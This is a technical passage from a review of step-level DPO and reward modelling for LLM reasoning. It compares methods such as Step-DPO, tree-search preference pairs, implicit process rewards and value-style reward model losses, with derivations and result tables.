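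$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{step}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^w\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^w\mid s)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^l\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^l\mid s)}\right)\right].$$

To see what this changes, suppose two complete solutions share an opening $p$, differ in the next step $a$, and then continue with different text $c$. If $\hat r$ is the implicit reward of a stretch of text, DPO on the whole solutions compares

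$$\hat r(y_w)-\hat r(y_l)=\big[\hat r(p)-\hat r(p)\big]+\big[\hat r(a^w)-\hat r(a^l)\big]+\big[\hat r(c^w)-\hat r(c^l)\big].$$

The first bracket is always zero. The step loss also drops the last bracket, so the text after the step gets no credit or blame from this pair. Most pairs of whole solutions don't share an opening, so DPO lowers the probability of correct early steps in the rejected solution. Lai and colleagues say this is why ordinary DPO does little for long mathematical reasoning.

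Zhang, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Preference Optimization*, treat the cancellation itself as a flaw in whole-solution DPO. In their example, two solutions share the opening "5 + 4 = 9 and 9 + 2 =", and then one gives 11 and the other 15, so only the last token gets a gradient. But such a pair contains no evidence about the opening, and a step pair doesn't train the opening either. Step-level training uses additional pairs to train the opening, at least one for each earlier step, and each pair needs its own label.

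### What a step label has to measure

Step pairs don't meet the DPO derivation's condition that both texts be complete. The starting value still cancels, but the values after the steps remain. Under the optimal policy,

$$\hat r(a^w)-\hat r(a^l)=\big[r(a^w)+V^*(s_w)\big]-\big[r(a^l)+V^*(s_l)\big],$$

where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the states after the two steps. Step labels therefore fit the derivation if they compare how well each solution is likely to end. A label for whether the step is correct in itself measures something else.

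In the plan example at $\beta=1$, the values after plans A and B are 0.865 and 0.620. A labeller who judges plans by these values should prefer plan A with probability $\sigma(0.245)$, or 56% of the time. DPO on those labels gives a policy that writes plan A 56% of the time, which matches the result from whole texts. If the labeller instead always picks plan A because it is the better plan, the labels don't show how much better it is, and the loss keeps falling as the probability of plan A approaches 1.

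*GPO* (2025) proves a similar result for values under the reference policy. If preferences between steps follow their advantages under that policy, step-level DPO has the same solution as

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\sum_t e^{A^{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(s_t,a_t)/\beta}\,\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

This amounts to imitating the reference policy's own steps, with more weight on those with a higher advantage. With plan advantages of $\pm0.15$, the policy writes plan A 57% of the time at $\beta=1$ and 95% at $\beta=0.1$. At $\beta=0.1$, the 95% figure is right unless the policy can learn to answer better after plan B, in which case the 62% from whole-text DPO is right. The equivalence holds only if the labels vary as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, so it fails if the step with the higher advantage always wins.

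### Locating the first wrong step

Lai and colleagues build their pairs from solutions that end in a wrong answer. GPT-4 or a person finds the first wrong step in each solution, and this becomes the rejected step. The model then writes several new continuations from the correct steps before the error. If a continuation reaches the right answer, its first step becomes the preferred step. GPT-4 or a person can check this step too, since a wrong step sometimes leads to a right answer.

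For 15 × 12 + 20, suppose the model splits the product correctly, writes "150 and 40, so the product is 190", and answers 210. In the preference pair, that second step is rejected and "150 and 30, so the product is 180" is preferred. If the model had corrected its mistake and answered 200, the solution would not have entered the data, and training would not have penalised the mistake.

The full dataset has about 10,000 pairs. In a comparison using 5,000 pairs, DPO raised the accuracy of a fine-tuned Qwen2 7B model on MATH from 54.8% to 55.0%, and Step-DPO raised it to 55.8%. For the 72B model, accuracy rose from 61.7% to 62.5% with DPO and 64.1% with Step-DPO. The test has 5,000 problems, so each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points. Step-DPO's advantage over DPO may be convincing for the larger model, but it isn't for the smaller one.

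Using the model's own text for the preferred step also seemed to help. When GPT-4 wrote the corrections, the 7B model scored 55.1%. Lai and colleagues argue that the policy assigns low probability to GPT-4's wording and has trouble learning to produce it.

The two steps in a pair are labelled by different criteria. A reader judged the rejected step to be wrong, while the preferred step led to a right answer at least once. On a hard problem, one success is weak evidence of how often the step would succeed.

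### Branches of a search tree

Tree search produces step pairs directly, because the model writes several alternatives for the next step at each branch. Zhang, Du and colleagues use tree-of-thought search, in which the model writes ten next steps from each state, rates them itself as "likely" or "impossible" to help, and continues from the best five. Steps on the final selected path become the preferred ones, and unselected alternatives from the same state become the rejected ones. About 200 questions yield some 6,500 pairs without anyone supplying the correct answers.

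They trained Llama 2 and Mistral models on question answering, fact checking and arithmetic. Average accuracy over seven datasets was 40.9% for Llama 2 7B, compared with 38.3% after fine-tuning on the selected paths alone. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 49.1% and 45.8%. When they paired whole paths instead of steps, accuracy on Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions, fell by 4.6% in relative terms. That is about 1.5 points, or two questions, so it is weak evidence that pairing steps works better.

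With Llama 2 7B, the search took 1,749 seconds per question, compared with 37 seconds for writing a single chain of reasoning. At that rate, 200 training questions take about 97 hours on one A100 processor. Once trained, the model answers at the normal speed.

Xie, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning*, estimate the value of each branch more explicitly. Their search scores a state by adding the policy's own confidence that the reasoning so far is correct to an outcome term, which is 1 for a finished right answer, −1 for a finished wrong answer and 0 for unfinished text. A step's immediate reward is the change in this score, and its $Q$ is that reward plus the estimated value of what follows. At each depth of the tree, the step with the highest $Q$ becomes the preferred step in a pair and the one with the lowest becomes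 the rejected step.

They also soften each label according to how often the search visited the two steps. If $h$ is the difference in log-ratios between the preferred and rejected steps, the loss is

$$-(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(\beta h)-\alpha\log\sigma(-\beta h),\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{N_w/N_l+1},$$

where $N_w$ and $N_l$ are the visit counts. The loss is lowest at $\beta h=\log(N_w/N_l)$. With 30 visits to one step and 10 to the other, the target gap is therefore 1.1, whereas a fixed label would push the gap up without limit. This restores some information about how much better a step is, though visit counts also reflect how the search chooses where to look.

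Xie and colleagues compared step pairs with pairs of whole chains, using a similar amount of computation for each. Both versions collected new pairs from the updated Mistral 7B policy as training went on. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Test | Before DPO | Whole chains | Step pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.9 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| MATH | 28.9 | 32.9 | 32.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 60.6 | 75.3 | 76.4 |
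| SciQ (science) | 80.8 | 87.6 | 88.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 54.1 | 63.1 | 74.8 |

Except on CommonsenseQA, step pairs and whole-chain pairs scored within about a point of each other. Most of the improvement over the starting model came from training on its own right and wrong attempts, whichever unit the pairs used. Step pairs did worse only on MATH, where their labels were also less accurate than the whole-chain labels (81.2% against 87.9%). Adding reference solutions to the search raised step-label accuracy to 97.9% and MATH accuracy to 34.7%. The whole-chain version didn't use reference solutions, so this gain reflects better labels more than smaller units.

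### Whole reasoning chains paired by final answer

Developers can avoid judging individual steps by pairing whole chains. They sample many solutions to each problem, check the answers, and pair a chain that reaches the right answer with one that reaches a wrong answer. Iterative reasoning preference optimisation, which Pang and colleagues introduced in 2024, repeats this process with the updated model. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the method as also penalising incorrect intermediate steps, but a label on the final answer can penalise a wrong step only along with everything else in the chain.

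Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, tested how much the reasoning in such chains matters. The task was to turn a question into an SQL database query. The standard training data contain only the correct queries, so they had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step reasoning leading to each one. They trained two versions of each of ten models, ranging from 6.7B to 15B parameters. One version wrote only the query, and the other reasoned first. For both versions, each DPO pair consisted of a preferred output whose query returned the right records and a rejected output whose query didn't.

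Averaged over the ten models, the share of correct queries on the Bird benchmark was:

| Output | After fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Query only | 58.8% | 58.6% |
| Reasoning, then query | 59.0% | 61.5% |

DPO improved all ten models that reasoned first but made six of the ten query-only models worse. The two versions performed about equally well after fine-tuning, so nearly all of the difference arose during DPO.

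One explanation is that reasoning states the important choices explicitly. When a model writes "these two tables connect through a third", DPO can make that choice more or less likely, whereas in a query written without reasoning the same choice is spread across the syntax. This is consistent with the errors of one Qwen2.5 7B model, where DPO fixed 18 of 56 errors in joining tables when the model reasoned first and 12 of 77 when it didn't.

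Liu and colleagues don't test whether the credit within the reasoning falls on the steps that decided the result. They do show one failed query in which a query-only model gave a very high implicit reward to a wrong token. The reasoning version had 16 times as many fine-tuning examples, and its outputs averaged about 400 tokens, compared with 44, so more varied data or longer text could explain part of the gain.

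The evidence that the reasoning made DPO more stable is better. In the query-only version of the 7B model, the average implicit reward of the model's own outputs kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall. The share of queries that wouldn't run rose from 2.0% to 19.6%. With reasoning, that share fell from 7.6% to 5.1%, and the implicit reward levelled off when accuracy did.

Building these pairs doesn't require a judge for individual steps, but it takes many samples. Liu and colleagues drew 16 solutions for each of 9,428 questions, discarded questions where all 16 were right or all were wrong, and kept one pair from each of the rest. For the 7B model this left 1,546 pairs, about one for every hundred solutions sampled.

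### Weighting tokens instead of cutting the text

Between whole chains and single steps lie losses that keep the complete texts but give their tokens different weights:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\sum_t w_t\,\hat r_t(y_w)-\sum_t w'_t\,\hat r_t(y_l)\Big).$$

Here $\hat r_t$ is the implicit reward of token $t$, and $w_t$ and $w'_t$ are the weights in the two texts. Ordinary DPO sets every weight to 1. A step pair gives the step a weight of 1 and everything after it a weight of 0. The weights in DPO-BMC and Se-DPO fall between these extremes.

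Unequal token weights leave some values in the comparison that a label on the finished texts doesn't account for. A token's ideal implicit reward is $r_t+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t)$, so each intermediate value $V^*(s_t)$ appears in the weighted sum with the coefficient $w_{t-1}-w_t$ and cancels only when neighbouring weights are equal. For a step pair, the value after the step remains, so the label has to account for it.

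Other methods vary the weight of whole steps. *TPO* (2024) adjusts each step's reward by how strongly the step correlates with the corresponding step in the other text, so that training concentrates on the steps where the two texts differ. *CPL* (2024) adds estimated advantages to step-level DPO, on the grounds that the gap in advantage varies widely from pair to pair. This addresses the problem with fixed labels if the advantage estimates are accurate.

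### The value estimate returns in the labels

Building preference pairs for single steps requires a person or an automated method to judge which of two unfinished solutions is more promising, although DPO had appeared to remove the need to value unfinished text. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists the usual sources of these labels: process reward models, values from tree search, and stronger language models acting as judges. In *Full-Step-DPO*, Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025) object that Step-DPO relies on people or GPT-4 to find errors, and they instead use a process reward model to score every step. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also trained a process reward model for its Step-DPO baseline, with labels based on at least eight sampled completions from each step.

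The policy can't always evaluate its own reasoning. Xie and colleagues measured how well their model's confidence separated good reasoning from bad, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. On MATH, the confidence scored 76.6 when the prompt included an example answer with the true solution and 48.1 when it didn't. So on competition mathematics, the self-evaluation was useful only when the model had the reference answer.

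Moving the valuation into the labels still has advantages. Developers can inspect and filter the pairs before training, and a mistaken label does limited damage because the policy can't search for texts that exploit it. PPO's value network, by contrast, has to keep up with a policy that changes at every update. But fixed labels also go out of date as the policy changes. When Xie and colleagues collected all their step pairs from the initial policy, accuracy on ARC-Challenge was 70.8%, compared with 76.4% when they kept collecting new ones.

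### Step pairs and online reinforcement learning

*A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) identifies lack of exploration as a main limitation of DPO, since training on a fixed set of pairs can't discover good solutions outside it. Collecting new pairs from the current policy, as Xie and colleagues do, removes much of this difference between DPO and online reinforcement learning. But online reinforcement learning can still use the size of every reward, while DPO uses only pairs, and usually only the order within each pair.

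Xie and colleagues compare their results with published ones for PPO with Math-Shepherd's step rewards, also on Mistral 7B. PPO improved its starting model by 6.4 points on GSM8K and 4.8 on MATH. DPO on step pairs improved its starting model by 4.8 and 3.3 points, or by 5.9 and 5.8 when the search used reference solutions. The starting models had been fine-tuned on different data, so the comparison is at best evidence that the two methods perform about equally well.

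Lai and colleagues also applied Step-DPO to DeepSeekMath-RL, a 7B model that had already gone through reinforcement learning, and its MATH accuracy rose from 51.7% to 53.2%. They take this as a sign that Step-DPO and reinforcement learning complement each other. However, there was no matching run that spent the same effort on more reinforcement learning, so the gain could equally come from the additional training and GPT-4's help in finding errors.

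Online training may require too much computation to be practical, whatever its accuracy. Liu and colleagues considered it infeasible for their database task because running the queries takes so much memory and processor time. With DPO, they could run the training queries once, in advance, and reuse the resulting pairs for eight passes of training.

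## Explicit and implicit rewards compared on unfinished text

Ordinary training doesn't determine how a reward model scores unfinished text, whereas adding up DPO's token rewards so far gives a score at any point. Researchers have measured how well both kinds of score work, and some have trained ordinary reward models to score unfinished text too.

### Steering text with a reward model for finished replies

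Some systems use a reward model without training the policy at all. At each position they add the reward model's score for the text so far to the frozen policy's log-probability, and pick or sample the next token by the total:

$$\mathrm{score}(a)=\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s_t)+w\,r_\phi(s_t,a),$$

where $w$ sets the strength of the steering. This is reward-guided decoding, and it depends almost entirely on scores for unfinished text.

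Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that training a reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss on finished texts allows it to give partial texts any score. In their extreme example, the model outputs 0 for all unfinished text and the right score at the last token. This model fits the preference data perfectly, but decoding with it follows the frozen policy until the last token, when the plan and nearly all of the answer are already set.

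To fix this, they cut both texts in a preference pair to the same length, keep the label, and train on the shortened pair as well. They do this for every length. Some labels will be wrong for the shortened texts, but the errors average out over many pairs. With enough data, the difference between two openings' scores is the log-odds that a reply with the first opening beats a reply with the second. In the plan example, annotators prefer a text with plan A to one with plan B 57% of the time, so plan A's score would lead by $\log(0.57/0.43)=0.28$, compared with a gap of 0.30 between the plans' expected rewards.

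Rashid and colleagues report that decoding with this reward model beat earlier guided decoding methods and roughly matched PPO and DPO. But this decoding doesn't reproduce the policy that reinforcement learning on finished replies would give, because each length of opening has its own best policy and decoding combines the policies for neighbouring lengths.

### Step scores from outcome labels

DPO's form of reward can also serve purely as a scorer. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, train a language model $\pi_\theta$ so that its implicit reward $r_\theta(y)$ separates right solutions from wrong ones. They use either the DPO loss on pairs or, for single solutions with a label $l$ of 1 or 0, the cross-entropy loss

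$$-l\log\sigma(r_\theta(y))-(1-l)\log\big(1-\sigma(r_\theta(y))\big).$$

They call the result an implicit process reward model, because it scores steps without ever seeing a step label. (*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) uses "implicit" more broadly, for any method that infers step rewards without step labels.) The score after step $t$ is the sum of the log-ratios so far, and it satisfies

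$$q_t=\sum_{i\le t}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid y_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid y_{<i})}=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r_\theta(y)/\beta}\mid y_{\le t}\big].$$

The second equality holds because the probabilities that $\pi_\theta$ assigns to all continuations sum to 1. The reward for step $t$ is $q_t-q_{t-1}$. The identity holds for any two language models and any loss, so it guarantees that the step scores agree with the network's scores for finished solutions, but not that those scores are correct.

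The right-hand side is an exponential average over the reference policy's continuations. It lies between their mean score, which a soft rollout label estimates, and their maximum, which a hard label estimates. Suppose right and wrong answers score 1 and 0, and leave out a constant that is the same for both plans. At $\beta=1$, plan A gets 0.865 and plan B 0.620. At $\beta=0.05$, the setting Yuan and colleagues used, the scores are 0.989 and 0.965, so the measure is close to a hard label and barely separates the plans. (Training can also stretch the scores themselves, so $\beta$ alone doesn't settle how close.)

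Yuan and colleagues argue that a score between the hard and soft labels should be more accurate than either, because hard labels are too high and soft labels too low when the policy can't finish a hard problem. But a score between two estimates can still be further from the truth than one of them.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B on eight solutions to each of 33,000 mathematics problems. The model then chose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each MATH-500 problem by comparing each solution's lowest step score. The solutions came from three generators.

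| Method of choosing a solution | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One solution, no choice | 39.1 |
| Untrained Llama's own log-probabilities | 45.8 |
| Math-Shepherd's rollout labels, same problems | 47.8 |
| Implicit reward, cross-entropy loss | 48.4 |
| Implicit reward, DPO loss | 50.4 |

Math-Shepherd needed about 39 times as much computation as the cross-entropy version, which is a strong argument for the implicit model on efficiency. However, the untrained model already provided more than half of the gain over a single solution. The test also involved choosing between finished solutions, where even poor step scores can do well.

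Although the DPO version scored text well, it solved only 25.8% of the problems itself, down from 45.2% before training. The version trained with KTO, a related loss for unpaired data, was the worst of the four scorers that Yuan and colleagues built. It was also the only one whose own solutions improved, to 46.6%. A DPO model's implicit reward and its writing should therefore be tested separately.

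### Training an explicit score at every token

An ordinary reward model can learn to score unfinished text if its loss covers the earlier positions. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, a paper from Meta, keeps the Bradley-Terry loss and adds two terms. If $r_k$ is the score after token $k$ and $K$ is the last token, they are

$$L_{\mathrm{LA}}=\sum_{k<K}\big(r_k-\mathrm{sg}[r_K]\big)^2,\qquad L_{\mathrm{sm}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_{k-1}-\mathrm{sg}[r_k]\big)^2.$$

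The symbol $\mathrm{sg}$, for "stop gradient", means that training treats the later score as a fixed target and changes only the earlier one.

The first term, lookahead consistency, compares each score with the final one. The average squared distance from a varying target is smallest at the target's mean. If the final score after plan A is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, giving the plan a score of $v$ has an expected loss of $0.8(v-1)^2+0.2v^2$, which is lowest at $v=0.8$, the expected final score.

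The second term, smoothness, compares each score only with the next. The score at the last position before the end converges to the average final score, the score before that converges to the average of those averages, and so on back to the start. An average of averages is the overall average, so each score again converges to the expected final score. Without the stop gradient, both scores in each comparison could move, and every middle score would settle halfway between the previous score and the average next one. Plans A and B would then get 0.725 and 0.575 instead of 0.8 and 0.5, and the difference between them would halve.

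Value networks learn from the same two kinds of target, the eventual reward and the next estimate. But here the target is the reward model's own final score, which may differ from what annotators wanted. The average is also over continuations in the preference data, whereas PPO needs one over the current policy's continuations.

Maystre, Barello and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency*, had applied a similar idea to classifiers that predict a text's label as it unfolds. Their loss, TC-λ, gives the prediction $p(s_t)$ the target

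$$z_t=\lambda^{T-t}\,y+(1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{k-1}\,p(s_{t+k}),$$

where $y$ is the true label and $T$ the last position. At $\lambda=1$, every position learns from the label. At $\lambda=0$, every position but the last learns from the next prediction.

Maystre and colleagues show why the next prediction can be the better training target. In a simple chain where $W$ different starting states lead at random into the same later states, using it makes the squared error $W$ times smaller, because the estimate for each starting state also draws on outcomes from the others. But two different openings of a text never lead to the same state, since the state contains everything written so far. Any gain on text has to come from the network treating similar openings alike. Maystre and colleagues accept that their theory doesn't strictly carry over to text, but report that verifiers trained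 this way were better at telling promising solutions to grade-school problems from unpromising ones after only a few tokens.

### Accuracy halfway through a reply

Nikulkov compared these methods on Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K, a set of about 80,000 preference pairs, with a tenth held out for testing. The starting models were Llama 3.1 8B and six sizes of Qwen3. The test measured how often each trained reward model picked the preferred reply, first given both full replies and then given only the first half of each. The table gives the two accuracies in that order, in per cent.

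| Starting model | Ordinary | Implicit (DPO) | TC-λ | Nikulkov's two terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9 / 48.0 | 78.2 / 73.6 | 84.0 / 52.6 | 84.2 / 63.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5 / 52.3 | 79.8 / 75.3 | 86.5 / 54.9 | 86.5 / 57.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3 / 50.4 | 83.3 / 78.0 | 89.7 / 64.5 | 89.7 / 78.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3 / 52.0 | 83.0 / 77.8 | 90.0 / 62.0 | 90.4 / 74.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2 / 60.1 | 83.4 / 79.7 | 92.5 / 86.3 | 93.6 / 88.7 |
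| Qwen3 32B | 93.5 / 60.1 | 82.6 / 78.3 | – | 93.6 / 88.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 / 51.1 | 84.4 / 79.8 | 92.3 / 71.7 | 92.5 / 84.7 |

Halfway through a reply, the ordinary reward models did little better than guessing, and the smallest did slightly worse than guessing. This weakness can't be seen from their accuracy on finished replies. The implicit models' accuracy fell by only 4 or 5 points when they saw half the text, but on finished replies they trailed the ordinary models by 6 to 11 points, and the gap widened with model size.

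Qi and colleagues found that DPO changes the start of a reply the most. This may be one reason the implicit models are steady, since much of the total score would already be in place at the midpoint.

Nikulkov's two terms kept almost all of the accuracy on finished replies. At the midpoint, they gave the best results with the largest models but were far behind the implicit models at 0.6B and 1.7B. Accuracy didn't rise steadily with size; it fell from 63.5% to 57.6% between the two smallest models and from 78.1% to 74.3% between 4B and 8B. With about 8,000 test pairs, chance in the choice of pairs accounts for only about half a point. The 14B and 32B models trained with half the batch size of the others and so made twice as many updates, which may explain part of their jump in accuracy.

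Differences in training may also have put the implicit models at a disadvantage. DPO was unstable in the software Nikulkov chose first, so the implicit models were trained in different software, and their learning rate was 20 times lower. The version of TC-λ used here also differs slightly from the original, because Nikulkov added it to the Bradley-Terry loss and used squared errors. At the chosen $\lambda$ of 0.95, the final score has a weight of 0.36 in the target 20 tokens before the end, but less than 0.0001 at 200 tokens before the end. In a long reply, the midpoint score is therefore trained almost entirely on neighbouring scores.

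Looking straight to the end seems to matter. With Llama and the weights used in the main experiment, smoothness alone gave a midpoint accuracy of 61.1%, lookahead alone 77.9%, and the two together 84.7%. But raising the lookahead weight to a hundred times the chosen value reduced accuracy on finished replies to 72.8%.

The midpoint scores also generalised to other data about as well as the final scores. A Llama model trained on the Skywork pairs got 75.4% on finished UltraFeedback replies and 71.1% at their midpoint. However, the partial scores are only approximately expected values, because when a partial score was high, the final score tended to be even higher.

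### Predicting the winner and crediting a step

High midpoint accuracy shows that the first half of a reply helps predict which reply annotators will prefer, but not that the model credits the right steps. Suppose a reward model identifies from the first sentence which of two writers produced a reply, outputs 1 for the stronger writer and −1 for the weaker, and never changes its score afterwards. If annotators usually prefer the stronger writer's replies, midpoint accuracy is high. But a step's credit is the change in score it causes, so every step after the first sentence gets zero credit.

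A model with perfect step credit can also have low midpoint accuracy. In the plan example, two random texts share a plan half the time, and when they do, nothing written so far can predict the label better than chance. When the plans differ, exact values predict it correctly 57% of the time. The best possible accuracy after the plan is therefore about 53%. Midpoint accuracy thus depends on how predictable the outcomes are as well as on the quality of the scores.

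ProcessBench, where a model has to find the first wrong step, comes closer to testing step credit. These are the F1 scores that Nikulkov reports:

| Reward model | Labels | GSM8K | MATH | Olympiad-Bench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two terms, Llama 8B, Skywork data | Preferences | 30.1 | 24.6 | 21.3 | 18.0 | 23.7 |
| Two terms, Llama 8B, maths data | Final answers | 68.9 | 47.7 | 34.8 | 28.3 | 44.9 |
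| Implicit (DPO), Llama 8B | Final answers | 72.1 | 46.0 | 28.0 | 26.7 | 43.2 |
| Same, without the reference policy | Final answers | 57.7 | 42.6 | 34.1 | 36.7 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | Steps | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |

The model in the first row picked the preferred reply from half the text 84.7% of the time, but it scored 23.7 at finding errors. Part of the shortfall comes from the switch to mathematics, because the model's training pairs were not specifically mathematical.

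Nikulkov's lead of 1.7 points over the implicit model is less certain than it looks, because the GSM8K part was used to choose each model's rule and cut-off for calling a step wrong. On the other three parts, the implicit model averaged 37.8 without its reference policy and 33.6 with it, while the model with the two terms averaged 36.9.

The gap to step-labelled models is much larger, and size explains little of it, since the Qwen team's 7B model scored 73.5. But step labels alone aren't enough. Two public step-labelled models built on the same Llama 8B scored 28.4 and 26.6, well below the implicit model, which used only final answers.

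ProcessBench, though, measures whether a step is correct, not how it affects the outcome. The ranking test that Kazemnejad and colleagues ran on value networks would measure that effect more directly. Value networks did little better than chance on it, and a reward model might do no better.

In one encouraging example, a reply listing the first ten Fibonacci numbers gave 10 instead of 8. The score from a reward model trained with the two terms dropped sharply at that number, then partly recovered as the later numbers turned out right. An ordinary reward model's scores were too noisy to show where the error was.

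### Step scores during reinforcement learning

PRIME, which Cui and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses an implicit process reward model while the policy trains. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes it, the policy samples several replies to each prompt, and the reward model learns online from whether their answers are right. Developers therefore don't have to collect step labels, and the reward model stays current as the policy's replies change. Each token's advantage combines the implicit rewards from that token onwards with the checked outcome, and both parts use RLOO's leave-one-out baseline. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025), which extends implicit rewards to agents that act over many turns, notes that PRIME works only when outcomes are either right or wrong.

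Without discounting, the implicit rewards from token $t$ to the end add up to $r_\theta(y)-q_{t-1}$. Apart from the leave-one-out baseline, this is the score of the finished reply minus the score of the text before the token. It has the same form as PPO's advantage at $\lambda=1$, so a plan's credit still varies with the answer that followed it. Crediting each step with its own change, $q_t-q_{t-1}$, would correspond to $\lambda=0$.

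Nikulkov used the reward model with the two extra terms as PPO's value network, with Llama 3.1 8B as the policy. In one version, a single frozen network provided both the final reward and the intermediate values. This cut peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%, and the policy's replies scored about the same on a separate reward model. In another version, a small trainable adapter on the same network provided the values. With Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, this version's replies won 33.7% of comparisons and ordinary PPO's won 34.3%, a difference well within chance. The adapter version saved as much memory but was 2% slower than ordinary PPO. The frozen version, which did save time, wasn't part of the Gemini comparison.

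All these runs used $\lambda=1$, where errors in the intermediate values don't bias the gradient. Equal quality shows that the scores were good enough to serve as a baseline, but it doesn't show whether they could assign credit at a low $\lambda$.

### Implicit rewards and unfamiliar wording

When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, they left open how well it would generalise to new kinds of data compared with an explicit reward model. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) tested this with Gemma and Mistral models in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained both kinds of reward on one preference dataset, then evaluated them on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. On the held-out pairs the two did about equally well, with the explicit model doing better in 52% of the comparisons. On the other datasets the explicit model did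 better in more than 90% of comparisons, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the problem to the words themselves. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the text. If an update changes only the final scoring layer, the score of a new text with representation $h$ changes in proportion to

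$$\langle h,\;h_w-h_l\rangle,$$

where $h_w$ and $h_l$ represent the preferred and rejected texts. A paraphrase usually has a similar representation, so its score moves in the same direction as the original's.

An implicit reward can change only by moving probability between tokens. Raising the probability of the preferred wording takes probability from competing tokens, which are often other ways of saying the same thing. Lowering the probability of the rejected wording gives probability to the tokens that compete with it. A paraphrase of the preferred text can therefore lose reward while a paraphrase of the rejected text gains it.

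The effect is easiest to see with replies of one token. Suppose the training data marks "yes" as preferred to "no", and only the output weights can change. The loss depends on the difference between the scores (logits) of those two tokens, so training changes only their output weights. "Sure" and "never" still have equal implicit rewards however long training lasts, and accuracy on such unseen pairs stays at 50%.

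In a controlled test, Razin and colleagues wrote four replies that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained four small models to prefer agreement. Both kinds of reward ranked the original replies perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit rewards remained perfect, but the implicit rewards were right only 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. This reversal doesn't always occur. In the one-step experiment of *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, the implicit rewards of similar texts rose together.

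Larger tests with six models of 1B to 8B gave a more mixed result. The figures are average accuracies in per cent:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Held-out pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Held-out pairs | 97.1 | 97.2 |
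| RewardMATH | Another mathematics set | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Razin and colleagues found that implicit rewards did worse than explicit ones when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. After training on chat, implicit rewards did better on a new subject, which Razin and colleagues don't explain. In Nikulkov's tests on RewardBench 2, which covers several subjects, explicit reward models did better at larger sizes. The 14B, 32B and Llama 8B explicit models scored 67 to 73, while the implicit ones scored 52 to 54. At 0.6B and 1.7B, the implicit models led by 13 points.

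An alternative explanation is that an implicit reward model has a harder task, because it must learn to write good replies as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model recognised correct routes 99.3% of the time, against 98.0% for the explicit model, but wrote none itself. It could do this because the implicit reward measures a change in probability. If training raises a correct route's probability from one in a billion to two in a billion, its implicit reward increases, but the model will still almost never write it.

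They also ruled out the representations of unfinished text as the cause of the weakness. An implicit reward uses the network's representation at every token, and the early ones might mislead because they don't yet capture the full meaning. But explicit reward models trained on the representations of all the tokens didn't show the same weakness.

The difference affects training when a reward model labels new pairs for further rounds of DPO. Lin and colleagues compared explicit and implicit reward models in this role with Gemma 2B, starting both runs from the same DPO policy. After two rounds, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 13.9% with the explicit model and 11.1% with the implicit one.

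Razin and colleagues tested only complete replies. If the same weakness affects single steps, DPO's credit for a plan would depend partly on how the plan is phrased. A developer could check this by rewording a step without changing its meaning and seeing whether it still ranks the same against an alternative step from the same point.

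## Pipelines, turns and debates: when other text comes in between

DPO's token-by-token derivation assumes that the policy's choice determines what comes next. This holds within one uninterrupted reply but fails in a pipeline, where one model's text is the input to a later model, tool or turn. Long tasks contain many such interruptions. Zhang cites a software engineering set-up where agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task.

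### DPO when the next state is random

Suppose an action $a_t$ can lead to several next states $s'$. The soft Bellman equation then contains the average value of those states:

$$Q^*(s_t,a_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)+\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s')\mid s_t,a_t\big].$$

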